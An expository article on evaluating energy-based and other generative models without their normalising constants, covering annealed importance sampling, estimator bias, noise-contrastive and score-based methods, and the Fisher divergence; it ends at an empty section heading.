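# Evaluating energy-based and other generative models without knowing their normalising constants

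## What the normalising constant is and why evaluation needs a way round it

A generative model is a probability distribution fitted to data (photographs, molecules, sentences), from which one can usually draw new examples of the same kind. Evaluating the model means asking how close its distribution is to the one that produced the data. We write p for the data distribution, which we know only through a finite set of examples, and q for the model; many papers swap the letters. The usual check is how much probability q assigns to examples held out of training, but for a large class of models nobody can compute this probability.

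Energy-based models are the best-known members of this class. Such a model consists of a function E, nowadays usually a neural network, that takes a data point x and returns one number, the energy of x. Low energy means high probability:

q(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

Dividing by the normalising constant Z, which physicists call the partition function, makes the total probability one. For discrete data, Z is a sum instead of an integral. Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, explain that this constant is worth accepting because E itself doesn't have to integrate to a particular value, so almost any regression network can serve as the energy, provided Z is finite. The problem is older than neural networks and also occurs in other kinds of model. *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2026) lists statistical models of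 social and other networks, spatial data on lattices, point patterns and permutations, all of which have normalising constants that are intractable.

### Why Z is out of reach

The Boltzmann machine is one of the oldest energy-based models. Applied to black-and-white images, it has a weight for each pair of pixels and a bias for each pixel. With the pixels coded as −1 and +1, Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, write its energy as E(x) = −½xᵀWx − xᵀb. An image of 28 by 28 pixels, a common size for pictures of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels and 306,936 pairs, so a laptop can compute its energy in under a millisecond.

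The normalising constant Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over every possible image x. If each pixel is either black or white, there are 16 possible 2 by 2 images. There are 2^25, or about 34 million, possible 5 by 5 images, and a computer can still add up that many terms easily. For 28 by 28 images, the number is 2^784, or roughly 10^236. A machine that added a billion billion terms per second would need about 10^218 seconds to compute Z, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

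Continuous data are no easier, because a grid with ten points per axis has 10^d points in d dimensions. Carbone (2024), in *Hitchhiker's guide on the relation of Energy-Based Models with other generative models*, concludes that only random sampling is left. This means drawing points from a reference density r that is easy to sample and has a known constant, then averaging exp(−E(x))/r(x). The average converges to Z, but Carbone warns that its variance will be huge or even infinite unless r closely resembles the model. With the images, for example, every draw from a uniform r looks like static. Suppose the images that carry nearly all the weight make up one part in 10^100 of the total. A billion draws will almost certainly miss all of them, and the estimate will be far too low even though it looks stable. The standard remedy is annealed importance sampling, which moves from r to q through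 many intermediate distributions.

### Likelihood, KL divergence and the missing term

The held-out log-likelihood is the average of log q(x) over examples set aside before training. Setting them aside matters because a model with no limits on it can achieve the best possible likelihood on the training set by putting all its probability on the examples in that set, as Pham (2026) explains in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, adds that this model has the worst possible likelihood on any test set that doesn't repeat the training examples.

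Held-out likelihood has a clean meaning in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the data distribution of log p(x) − log q(x). The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, since swapping p and q changes its value. Rearranging the definition gives

average of log q(x) over p = −KL(p‖q) − H(p)

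where H(p), the entropy of the data, is the same for every model. So the model with the higher held-out likelihood has the smaller KL divergence (up to sampling error), and the gap between two models' likelihoods estimates the gap between their divergences. Nobody has to know p. What the number can't do is certify a model on its own. A perfect model scores −H(p), not zero, and Carbone notes that most estimates of H(p) from samples suffer in high dimensions. An average log-likelihood of −90 might be superb or dreadful.

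For an energy-based model, log q(x) = −E(x) − log Z, so the average held-out log-likelihood is minus the average energy of the held-out data, minus log Z. The average energy is easy to compute, but log Z requires the sum over 10^236 terms.

We can compare the probabilities of two points under the same model without knowing the normalising constant Z, because Z cancels and log q(x₁) − log q(x₂) equals E(x₂) − E(x₁). If two images have energies 3 and 5, the one with energy 3 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. Dai and Du make the same point about prediction, where one can pick the most likely output for a given input by comparing energies, without computing Z.

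Z does not cancel when we compare two different models. Suppose model A gives the held-out data an average energy of 10 and model B gives 12, so A looks better. If log Z is 5 for A and 1 for B, the average log-likelihoods are −15 and −13, and B is actually better. A model that assigns low energy to everything, data and junk alike, has a large Z, which lowers its likelihood. Energy also has no natural zero. Subtracting 100 from A's energy everywhere would multiply its Z by e^100 and leave the distribution unchanged, so a model's owner could report any average energy they liked.

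Setting each model's minimum energy to zero doesn't make energies comparable between models. Dai and Du plot two one-dimensional densities, one narrow and one broad, whose energies both have a minimum of exactly zero. The relative weights they report imply that the broad density's Z is about 2.6 times the narrow one's. The narrow density's peak is therefore about 2.6 times as high as the broad one's, even though the energy at both peaks is zero.

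### The score

One quantity escapes the problem entirely. The score of a model is the gradient of its log-density with respect to the data point x:

∇ₓ log q(x) = −∇ₓE(x) − ∇ₓ log Z = −∇ₓE(x)

The score is the gradient of the log-density with respect to x, a vector that points in the direction in which log-density rises fastest. It doesn't depend on Z, because Z is the same at every x and so has zero gradient. For example, a bell curve with E(x) = x²/2 has Z = √(2π), but its score is just −x. For a neural network, the automatic differentiation used in training also gives the score, with little extra computation.

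In principle, discarding Z loses no information. Song and Kingma argue that if two log-densities have equal gradients, or scores, everywhere, they can differ only by a constant, which must be zero because both densities total one. Distributions with matching scores are therefore the same. The weakness of this argument is that the scores must match everywhere, including in regions where there are no data to check them against.

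Statisticians also use "score" for the gradient with respect to a model's parameters. Z does not drop out of that gradient, because it changes with the parameters. The score used here does not exist for the black-and-white images above, because each pixel is either on or off, and a derivative requires values that vary continuously.

### Samples from an energy

*How Generative Models Generate* (2026) notes that drawing samples from an energy function generally requires a separate sampler, most often Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC is a random walk designed to visit each region, in the long run, in proportion to its probability under q. The classic version, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, proposes a point x′ near the current point x. If the proposal is as likely to step from x′ to x as from x to x′, the algorithm accepts x′ with probability min(1, exp(E(x) − E(x′))) and otherwise stays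 at x. It always accepts a step that lowers the energy, and it accepts a step that raises the energy by 2 about 14% of the time. The acceptance probability depends only on the energy difference, so Z cancels again.

Langevin sampling uses the score to choose better steps. It moves x a little way along the score, adds Gaussian noise, and repeats. The samples follow q exactly only in the limit of infinitely many, infinitely small steps.

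In practice, sampling runs stop before the chain has converged. A chain that starts in one cluster of the distribution may never reach another, and its output may not show this. Pham therefore uses a separate symbol for the distribution that a finite run produces. Samples from an energy-based model depend on both the model and the sampler, so bad samples don't by themselves show that the model's density is wrong.

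### What each kind of model makes available

Other families of generative models avoid Z by restricting what the model can be.

A normalising flow passes simple random noise through an invertible function. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the change-of-variables formula gives the density of the output from the density of the noise and a factor for how much the function stretches or squeezes space, so the result is already normalised. Autoregressive models, which predict each component from those before it, also have exact likelihoods.

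A variational autoencoder (VAE) draws a hidden variable z, feeds it to a network and adds noise to the output to produce x. The probability of x is an integral over every z that could have produced it. This integral is intractable, though a lower bound is available. Because the integral changes with x, unlike the single constant missing from an energy-based model, even the probabilities of two points under the same VAE can't be compared exactly.

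A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a classifier that tries to tell the generator's output from real data. A GAN provides only samples. If the generator's random input has fewer dimensions than the data, its outputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface in the data space and, as *Machine Learning* points out, almost every real example has likelihood zero.

A diffusion model learns the scores of noise-blurred versions of the data at many noise levels, then generates samples by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that diffusion models provide no closed-form likelihood, while *Machine Learning* says they provide exact log-likelihoods. Both claims are defensible because no formula gives the likelihood of x directly, but a related differential equation defines a continuous flow, and solving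 it numerically gives the log-likelihood under that flow, up to the solver's error.

| Model | Energy | Score | Exact likelihood | Exact samples | Approximate samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based model | Yes | Yes, for continuous data | No: Z is missing | Rarely | Yes, by MCMC |
| Normalising flow | Yes, with Z = 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Diffusion model | Usually not | Yes, learned at each noise level | No formula; numerical solution only | No | Yes, by many small steps |
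| Variational autoencoder | No | No | No: a lower bound | Yes | Not needed |
| GAN | No | No | No | Yes | Not needed |

An evaluator can draw as many samples as they want from a GAN but can't compute its density. With an energy-based model, they can compute the density up to an unknown constant factor, but they don't have trustworthy samples.

### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

"Evaluating a model" can mean testing whether it fits, ranking it against others, or checking a sampler. People confuse these tasks partly because the same formula often appears in all three.

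**Testing whether one model fits.** Here we trust the data and question the model. A goodness-of-fit test starts from the hypothesis that the data came from the model q, computes a statistic that tends to be small if the hypothesis is true, and rejects the model when the statistic exceeds a threshold. *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy* (2025) sets out a version in which the hypothesis is that the data came from some member of a family with free parameters. The test's level is the chance that it rejects a correct model, and its power is the chance that it rejects a wrong one. At the usual level of 0.05, a test rejects about one correct model in twenty. A low level alone doesn't make a test useful, because a test that never rejects anything has a level of zero but also a power of zero.

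Both the test statistic and its threshold have to be computed without the unknown normalising constant Z. The threshold would normally be found by simulating many datasets from the model. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (Liu, Mackey and Oates, 2026) describes the usual substitute, a bootstrap that attaches random signs to terms computed from the one real dataset.

Passing a goodness-of-fit test is weak evidence that a model is good, because a poor model can pass if the dataset is small. With enough data, the test will reject any model that is slightly wrong, as every model of real images is. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) observes that existing kernel tests mostly address whether the model matches the data distribution exactly, when a user may want to know whether it is close enough.

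If a model can produce samples with little compute, a two-sample test can compare them with data without using the density. *Learning to Validate Generative Models* (2025) applies this test to normalising flows, with either the true distribution or the model as the reference. The first choice needs only one calibration for all models, whereas the second provides unlimited reference samples but needs a separate calibration for each model. The two choices generally give different results when there is a detectable mismatch between the model and the true distribution.

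Many of these tests use a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2ℓ²), equals 1 for identical points, 0.61 at distance ℓ and 0.01 at distance 3ℓ, so the user's choice of ℓ determines which points count as near. A kernel must be symmetric, and the weighted sum of all pairwise similarities, Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), must never be negative, whatever the points and weights. This condition lets the kernel define a space of smooth functions and ensures that squared distances built from it are never negative. Comparing the raw distances from different kernels tells us little. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) gives the simplest example, in which multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies the squared distance by the same constant even though the distributions are unchanged. The paper's remedy is to compare kernels by the power of the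 tests they yield.

Pass-or-fail tests don't rank models, because with enough data every candidate fails. To rank them, we need to know which model is closest to the data distribution and whether its lead is larger than sampling noise. If Z is known, we can use held-out likelihood for both. Without Z, we need another measure of closeness that is comparable across models, and the winner can depend on which measure we choose.

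**Judging a sampler against a known target.** In Bayesian statistics, the target is a posterior distribution proportional to the prior times the likelihood, and its normalising constant Z is typically intractable. The analyst takes this target as given and wants to know whether the MCMC output represents it. Successive points in a chain depend on one another, which violates the assumption behind tests built for independent data. The output is also never exactly right, so a measure of its error is more useful than a yes-or-no answer.

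Liu and colleagues give an example in which Langevin sampling, limited to 1,000 steps, is applied to a target made of several Gaussian clusters. If the step size is too small, the chain fails to explore the target, and if it is too large, the chain settles into the wrong distribution or diverges. The error in the estimated means and variances was lowest at a step size of about 0.01. In a real problem, a practitioner could not compute that error but could compute a Stein discrepancy, which needs only the target's score and the sampled points. The discrepancy was also lowest at about 0.01.

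## Estimating the constant and reporting a likelihood

Training an energy-based model by maximum likelihood doesn't require knowing its normalising constant, Z. It needs only the gradient of log Z with respect to the model's parameters, which Song and Kingma show is minus the energy's parameter gradient, averaged over samples from the model. Reporting a likelihood, however, requires an estimate of log Z itself, and any error in that estimate changes the reported log-likelihood by the same amount.

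### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, introduced in the previous section, estimates Z from draws of a reference density r. It works for any r that is positive everywhere, because

Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx = ∫ r(x) · [exp(−E(x)) / r(x)] dx

The bracket is the weight w(x) of a draw, and the estimate Ẑ is the mean weight of N draws. It is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is Z for any N.

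A single estimate can still be useless. The variance of Ẑ/Z is (M − 1)/N, where M is the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. Suppose the model is a standard bell curve in every dimension and the reference has the same shape but twice the variance. In one dimension this is a close match, with M = 2/√3 ≈ 1.155. Each added dimension multiplies M by the same factor, so M is 4.2 in 10 dimensions, about 1.8 million in 100, and about 10^49 in the 784 dimensions of a small digit image. The evaluator would then need about 10^49 draws to reduce the typical error to the size of Z. A reference that is too narrow is worse. If its variance is half the model's or less, M is infinite even in one dimension, which is a simple case of the infinite variance that Carbone warns about.

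### Annealed importance sampling

Neal (1998), in *Annealed Importance Sampling*, replaced the single jump from r to the model with many short ones. The physicist Christopher Jarzynski independently found essentially the same method for computing free energies, which are minus log Z. The usual intermediate densities are

fₖ(x) = r(x)^(1−βₖ) · exp(−βₖE(x)), with 0 = β₀ < β₁ < … < βₙ = 1

so that f₀ is the reference and fₙ is exp(−E). None of the densities in between needs a known constant. One run goes as follows:

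1. Draw x₀ from r and set the weight w to 1.
2. At stage k, multiply w by fₖ(xₖ₋₁)/fₖ₋₁(xₖ₋₁).
3. Move xₖ₋₁ to xₖ with a few MCMC steps designed for the density fₖ, then go on to stage k + 1.
4. After stage n, record w.

The average of w over N independent runs is Ẑ. In practice the computer adds logarithms, and with these densities

log w = Σₖ (βₖ − βₖ₋₁) · [−E(xₖ₋₁) − log r(xₖ₋₁)]

The MCMC steps don't have to converge. They only have to leave their own density unchanged, so that a point distributed according to fₖ before the move still has that distribution afterwards. With two stages the proof takes one line. Writing T₁(x₀→x₁) for the chance of moving from x₀ to x₁, the average weight is

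∫∫ r(x₀) · [f₁(x₀)/r(x₀)] · T₁(x₀→x₁) · [f₂(x₁)/f₁(x₁)] dx₀ dx₁ = ∫ f₁(x₁) · [f₂(x₁)/f₁(x₁)] dx₁ = ∫ f₂(x₁) dx₁ = Z

The first equality holds because r cancels and T₁ leaves f₁ unchanged. The same cancellation occurs at each additional stage. Metropolis–Hastings steps satisfy the condition exactly. Langevin steps without an accept-or-reject stage satisfy it only approximately, so the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased. If the moves do nothing, the factors multiply to fₙ(x₀)/f₀(x₀) and the method reduces to ordinary importance sampling.

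To work out how many stages are needed, Neal assumes that each move produces an independent draw from its density. With n stages, the variance of log w is then roughly σ₀²/n for some constant σ₀². Because the weights are uneven, N runs are only as informative as N/exp(σ₀²/n) equally weighted ones. The total computation needed for a given accuracy is lowest at n = σ₀², where log w has variance 1. If the dimensions are independent, σ₀² is proportional to their number, so the computation grows linearly with dimension, whereas for plain importance sampling it grows exponentially.

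Neal's first test used a six-dimensional Gaussian centred at 1 in every coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a standard Gaussian centred at zero as the reference. The true constant was 0.000248. With 200 distributions and 1,000 runs, he estimated it as 0.000236, with a standard error of 0.000008. For the same computing time, using many distributions with few MCMC steps at each gave steadier weights than using few distributions with many steps.

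His second test added another cluster, centred at −1, that was half as wide and held two thirds of the probability. Only 27 of the 1,000 runs ended there, because the narrow cluster holds much less of the probability in the intermediate densities. Raising a density to a power below one shrinks the advantage of a tall, narrow peak, and at β = 0.5 the cluster holds only about 15% of the total. By the time it becomes dominant, the chains can no longer cross the gap. The few runs that reached it received very large weights, and the estimate was 0.000766 ± 0.000127, against a true value of 0.000744.

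Neal then asked what 100 runs would have shown. There was a probability of about 7% that all of them would have missed the narrow cluster. Using the first 100 runs that had missed it, he estimated the constant as 0.000228, with a standard error of 0.000020. This estimate is less than a third of the true constant, although its standard error suggests it is accurate to within 9%.

### Why the reported likelihood comes out too high

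The log-likelihood contains −log Z, and the logarithm of an unbiased estimate Ẑ is a biased estimate of log Z. The logarithm curve bends downwards, so an underestimate of Z lowers log Ẑ by more than an equally large overestimate raises it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of log Ẑ is therefore at most log Z, so on average the model looks better than it is.

Suppose Ẑ is 0.5Z or 1.5Z with equal probability, so its mean is Z. Since log 0.5 = −0.693 and log 1.5 = 0.405, the error in log Ẑ averages −0.144. The reported log-likelihood is therefore too high by an average of 0.144 nats per data point (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). A larger test set doesn't help, because every test point shares the same Ẑ.

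*Complexity Analysis of Normalizing Constant Estimation* (Guo, Tao and Chen, 2025) uses an identity from physics that gives the exact gap between log Z and the average of log w for a single run. The identity compares two distributions over routes x₀, x₁, …. The forward distribution describes annealing runs, and the backward distribution describes runs that start from a true model sample and go back to the reference. The average of log w is lower than log Z by the KL divergence from the forward distribution to the backward one, so the gap is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

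Averaging the weights from a large number N of runs before taking the logarithm reduces the bias to roughly the relative variance of one weight divided by 2N. This is about 0.0006 nats in Neal's first test and 0.014 in the two-cluster test. Jensen's inequality gives the direction of this bias, but missing a cluster causes a much larger error. The estimate from the 100 runs that missed one overstates the likelihood by 1.18 nats.

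Large underestimates of Z are also a greater risk than large overestimates. Because Ẑ is never negative and has mean Z, it exceeds aZ with probability at most 1/a, so log Ẑ overestimates log Z by more than 3 nats at most 5% of the time. Underestimates have no similar bound, and they inflate the reported likelihood. Comparisons therefore favour whichever model is harder to sample, since the runs miss more of its probability.

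Salakhutdinov and Murray brought the method to neural networks in 2008 by applying it to restricted Boltzmann machines, whose weights connect the pixels only to a layer of hidden on-off units. They reported a log-likelihood of about −86 nats per held-out digit image for a model with 500 hidden units. Choosing the annealing schedule carefully does not remove the optimistic bias from such estimates.

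The same reasoning applies to language models. In 2020, Deng and colleagues used a model that multiplies the probability an ordinary language model r gives to a text by exp(−E). Its normalising constant Z is the average of exp(−E) over texts drawn from r, and plain importance sampling may work because r is close to the final model. Researchers usually report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, and an underestimate of Z makes it too low. For a text of 100 tokens, underestimating log Z by 1 nat lowers perplexity by about 1%.

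### Bounds from the other side

A likelihood that errs on the optimistic side would be less troublesome next to one that errs on the pessimistic side. Running the annealing in reverse provides it. Draw a sample from the model itself, pass it back through the intermediate densities to the reference using the time-reversed moves, and compute w from the same formula. The forward and backward route distributions in Guo and colleagues' identity differ by a factor of Z/w, and a ratio of two probability distributions averages 1 under the distribution in its denominator. So, over backward runs,

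average of 1/w = 1/Z

Jensen's inequality now gives a bound in the opposite direction, so the negative logarithm of the averaged 1/w is on average at least log Z. The two estimates bracket log Z on average, and the gap between them bounds the expected error of each. Running both directions is called bidirectional Monte Carlo.

This guarantee requires the starting points to be exact samples from the model, which nobody has for a typical energy-based model. In Neal's example, suppose MCMC supplies starting points only from the wide cluster, which holds a third of the probability. The average of 1/w is then about 2.9/Z, which is the fraction of forward runs that end in that cluster (0.973) divided by the cluster's true probability (1/3) and by Z. The "upper bound" on Z is therefore about 0.000255. This is close to the 0.000228 from the 100 forward runs, but the true constant is roughly three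 times as large as either figure.

Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov partly solved this problem in 2015. They treated the annealing procedure itself as a generative model, since running it produces samples, and started the reverse runs from test images. This gives a pessimistic estimate of the images' likelihood under the annealing procedure, which approximates the energy-based model and approaches it as the number of stages grows.

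Exact samples do exist for variational autoencoders and other models that turn a hidden random vector z into data. The intractable quantity in these models is the probability of a data point x, which is also the normalising constant of the distribution of z given x. If the evaluator generates x from the model, the z that produced it is an exact sample from that distribution. Wu and colleagues used this in 2017 to check annealed estimates for variational autoencoders and GANs, after adding Gaussian noise to the GANs' output to give it a density. On handwritten digits, the autoencoders scored hundreds of nats above GANs of the same size, far more than estimator error could explain. The check covers only simulated data, so applying it to real images assumes that the estimator is at least as accurate on them. The bias also reverses, because the estimated constant is now the likelihood itself.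 The annealed estimate is too low on average and makes the model look worse than it is.

### How hard the problem is

For a long time, theory covered these estimators mainly in the limit of many runs or for targets with a single peak. Guo and colleagues bound the cost of annealed importance sampling for general targets. They ask for a relative error of at most ε with a probability of at least 3/4, and count evaluations of the energy's gradient. The dominant term is of order

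d β² A² / ε⁴

where d is the dimension, β (here not an annealing temperature) limits how fast the gradient can change, and A is the "action" of the path of intermediate densities. The action adds up, along the path, the squared speed at which probability has to travel. Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 16.

For two equal clusters of unit width at a distance m, and intermediate densities of the standard kind, Guo and colleagues prove that the action A grows at least as fast as m⁴·exp(m²/40). Going from m = 10 to m = 20 multiplies this bound by about 29,000. The action is so large because, near the end of the path, probability has to move between the clusters across a region that contains almost none. Annealed importance sampling failed in the experiments, although the theorem doesn't prove that it must. A large action only weakens an upper bound on the computation needed.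 On four clusters in two dimensions, the method returned 0.2042 of the true constant, with a standard deviation of 0.0008 across repetitions. An evaluator would have overstated the likelihood by 1.59 nats per point, and repeating the estimate would not have revealed the error.

A path that blurs the model with more and more noise works better. The clusters drift together and merge, and the action is at most βd plus the average squared length of x. In the same test, two estimators built on this path returned 1.00 times the true constant, with standard deviations of about 0.08. However, the scores of the blurred densities have no known formula and must be estimated along the way. For some variants, the published bound on the computation required grows exponentially with dimension.

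### Learning the constant by classification

Another approach treats log Z as one more parameter to learn. In noise-contrastive estimation, a classifier sees equal numbers of real data points and draws from a known noise density r, and has to tell them apart. The best possible classifier assigns x the log-odds log p(x) − log r(x). The developer builds a classifier with log-odds

F(x) = −E(x) − c − log r(x)

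and fits the energy and the number c together. If the energy network is flexible enough and the data plentiful, −E(x) − c approaches log p(x), and c approaches log Z. Maximum likelihood can't learn c in this way, because lowering c would raise the apparent likelihood of every data point without limit. In the classifier, lowering c also makes noise look like data, which costs accuracy.

The learned c equals log Z only when the energy fits the data, which is a weakness when c is used for evaluation. Suppose a fixed energy gives two possible outcomes relative weights of 4 and 1, so that Z = 5, while the data and the noise both split evenly between the outcomes. The loss is then smallest at c = log 4. The model's "probabilities" are 1 and 0.25, which add up to 1.25, and the log-likelihood is too high by 0.22 nats. Estimating c with samples from the model instead of the data would fix this, but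 such samples are hard to get.

Noise-contrastive estimation also fails when data and noise barely overlap. If the classifier's log-odds are around +500 on data and −500 on noise, changing c by 100 nats hardly affects its loss, so the training data barely constrain c. The usual remedy is to add intermediate noise levels and compare neighbouring ones. Yu, OuYang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences*, argue that this isn't enough. Comparing the same point at different noise levels still relies on regions with few samples, and comparing nearby points at one noise level fails to capture the relative weights of separate clusters (discussed in a later section). Their method compares pairs that differ in both position and noise level, moving each point roughly as the noising process or its reverse would.

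### Energies that come out normalised

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, determine the constant at high noise, where the distribution of noisy images is nearly Gaussian and its constant is known. Their network takes a noisy image y and the noise variance t, and returns an energy U(y, t) for the distribution of images with that much noise. Training fits the derivatives of U with respect to y and t. Fitting the derivative in y trains the network to remove noise, as in a diffusion model. Fitting the derivative in t makes the constant missing from U the same at every noise level.

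At a very high noise level t_max the image hardly matters, and y follows a Gaussian distribution whose average energy is (d/2)·log(2πe·t_max). So the missing constant comes from a simple subtraction:

U(y, t) → U(y, t) − [average of U at t_max] + (d/2)·log(2πe·t_max)

The corrected U at zero noise estimates −log q(x) and can be computed in one pass through the network. On a single graphics processor, the network scored 50,000 images in 12 seconds, whereas integrating the outputs of an ordinary score network takes more than three hours. Training took 120 hours instead of 32.

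This procedure does not force exp(−U) to integrate to one. If the learned derivative in t is slightly wrong, the error accumulates from the highest noise level down to zero, and Guth and colleagues have no theorem that bounds it. To test whether the values are reproducible, they trained two networks on separate sets of images. With 100,000 images each, the two networks gave nearly identical probabilities to every image. This rules out large random error, but not a bias that both networks share.

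Testing on a density whose true likelihood is known is more informative. Yu and colleagues built one in 784 dimensions by placing a Gaussian with a variance of 0.01 around each of 100 digit images. The true density's average negative log-likelihood can be calculated as about −688 nats, which is the lowest value a correctly normalised model can reach on average. After a separate normalisation by importance sampling, dual score matching scored −684 and the best practical version of Yu and colleagues' own method scored −681. Noise-contrastive estimation across noise levels alone scored −607, and a model trained only to remove noise scored −536.

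Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, extend the idea to correlated noise, with a covariance matrix Σ in place of the single variance. The correction has the same form, with ½·log det(2πeΣ) as the known average energy. Their application requires the constant because identifying the kind of damage in an image involves comparing the image's probability under different values of Σ, and these comparisons are valid only if all the densities are normalised on the same scale.

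A normalised model of photographs can also score other collections of images. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) does this for synthetic datasets, using a model of small grey-scale photographs, and reports both the mean and the spread of the energies. Noise-like datasets have high energies, while over-concentrated ones have energies in too narrow a range, a fault that the mean alone could miss.

### Likelihoods of diffusion models

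For diffusion models, the likelihood comes from the continuous flow mentioned in the previous section. This flow, dx/dt = vₜ(x), is built from the learned scores and carries data at time 0 to pure noise at time T. As points spread out along the flow, density falls at a rate equal to the divergence of v, the sum over coordinates of how fast each component of v changes along its own axis. So

log q(x) = log q_T(x_T) + ∫₀ᵀ div vₜ(xₜ) dt

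where x_T is the point at which the flow starting from x ends, and q_T is the Gaussian noise density. The evaluator solves the two equations together.

Computing the divergence takes the most computation, because the time for an exact calculation grows with the square of the dimension. Hutchinson's estimator is a common, faster alternative. It multiplies the matrix of derivatives on both sides by a random vector, which gives the divergence on average. The estimate enters the log-likelihood linearly, so its noise causes no Jensen bias and largely averages out over a test set.

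Much recent work tries to reduce the computation this takes. *StAD* (Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues, 2026) trains a small second network to predict the divergence. On colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, it was more than seven times as fast as Hutchinson's estimator with one random vector. The average negative log-likelihood rose from 3.403 to 3.428 bits per dimension on the CIFAR-10 dataset, and from 3.783 to 3.856 on ImageNet. (Bits per dimension are nats divided by log 2 and by the number of pixel values.) With 3,072 pixel values per image, the ImageNet increase comes to about 155 nats per image. Jagwani and colleagues also describe two other methods from 2026. Ai and colleagues train one model to produce both quick samples and quick likelihoods, while Rehman and colleagues build generators that need only a few steps and have likelihoods accurate enough for importance sampling.

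A variational bound takes less computation. The model's denoising error, summed over all noise levels with suitable weights, gives an upper bound on the average negative log-likelihood, as a later section explains. Any gap between the bound and the true value makes the model look worse than it is.

### Reading the published figures

Papers on image models often put all these kinds of numbers in one table. The figures below are for ImageNet64, a set of photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and come from the comparisons by Guth and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues. Lower values are better.

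| Model | Type | Kind of figure | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Normalising flow | Normalised | 3.81 |
| PixelCNN | Autoregressive | Normalised | 3.57 |
| VDM | Diffusion | Upper bound | 3.40 |
| Dual score matching | Energy-based | Estimate | 3.36 |
| Flow matching | Continuous flow | Normalised | 3.31 |
| TarFlow | Normalising flow | Normalised | 2.99 |
| Yu and colleagues' method, with an added denoising loss | Energy-based | Estimate | 2.94 |

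Guth and colleagues warn that choices outside the model can change such a figure by 0.5 bits per dimension or more. These choices include how the photographs were shrunk, whether training included mirror images, how the evaluator converts between whole-number pixel values and a continuous density, and whether the figure is exact, a bound or an estimate. For a colour image with 12,288 pixel values, 0.5 bits per dimension is about 4,260 nats.

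First place in this table therefore means little. The lead of 2.94 over TarFlow's 2.99 is a tenth of that variation, and the two models use different processing for both the photographs and the pixel values. The gap between 2.94 and 3.36 is better evidence because the two energy-based models use the same image preparation and the same method of fixing the constant. But that comparison still depends on two estimates of log Z, neither of which has a bound on its error.

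## Comparing gradients: the Fisher divergence and the Hyvärinen score

An evaluator who can't compute Z can still compare models by their scores, the gradients of their log-densities. The Fisher divergence averages, over the data distribution, the squared distance between the data's score and the model's:

F(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) · ‖∇ log p(x) − ∇ log q(x)‖² dx

Lyu (2012) points out in *Interpretation and Generalization of Score Matching* that the Fisher divergence has much in common with the KL divergence. Both are zero when the two densities agree and positive otherwise, and both change value when p and q are swapped. The formula for the Fisher divergence doesn't involve Z, but it contains ∇ log p, the score of the data, which is unknown.

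### Removing the data's score

Aapo Hyvärinen solved this problem in 2005 with integration by parts. Multiplying out the square gives

F(p‖q) = ∫ p‖∇ log p‖² dx + ∫ p‖∇ log q‖² dx − 2∫ p ∇ log p · ∇ log q dx

Only the last integral mixes the two scores. Since p ∇ log p = ∇p, it equals ∫ ∇p · ∇ log q dx, and in one dimension

∫ p′ (log q)′ dx = [p (log q)′] − ∫ p (log q)″ dx

The square bracket is the difference between the values of p (log q)′ at the two ends of the line, which is zero if p falls off fast enough. Repeating this for each coordinate gives

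F(p‖q) = J(p) + average over p of S(x, q)

S(x, q) = ‖∇ log q(x)‖² + 2Δ log q(x)

Here J(p) is the average of ‖∇ log p‖², which is the same for every model, and Δ is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives along each coordinate. S is the Hyvärinen score, which is a single number, not a gradient as its name might suggest, and lower is better. For an energy-based model it equals ‖∇E‖² − 2ΔE, so it is low where the energy is nearly flat and curves upwards, as at the bottom of a valley. Some papers halve both F and S, which doesn't change how models rank.

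The derivation needs log q to be twice differentiable, the average squared scores to be finite, and p ∇ log q to vanish at infinity and at any edge of the data. The last condition can fail for waiting times, which have an edge at zero. Suppose they follow the density exp(−x) for x > 0, and the model is λ exp(−λx). The model's log-density is a straight line with slope −λ, so S = λ² at every point, and the flattest model gets the best average whatever the data. The true Fisher divergence is (λ − 1)² = λ² − 2λ + 1, which is smallest at λ = 1. The average of S lacks the −2λ term, which comes from the edge at zero. In 2007 Hyvärinen fixed this by multiplying the difference between the scores by x, which is zero at the edge. The average to minimise is then 2λ² − 4λ, which is smallest at λ = 1.

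Kinks in the log-density cause the same failure. *A discussion of "Bayesian model selection based on proper scoring rules"* (2015) gives the example of the Laplace distribution, whose log-density −|x|/b has a corner at zero. All its curvature is at that corner, where a held-out point almost never falls, so the computed S is 1/b² everywhere and the flattest model again gets the best score. Neural networks built from rectified linear units give energies made entirely of linear pieces joined at such corners, so a developer needs a smooth network to use the Hyvärinen score.

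### A proper scoring rule without a known zero

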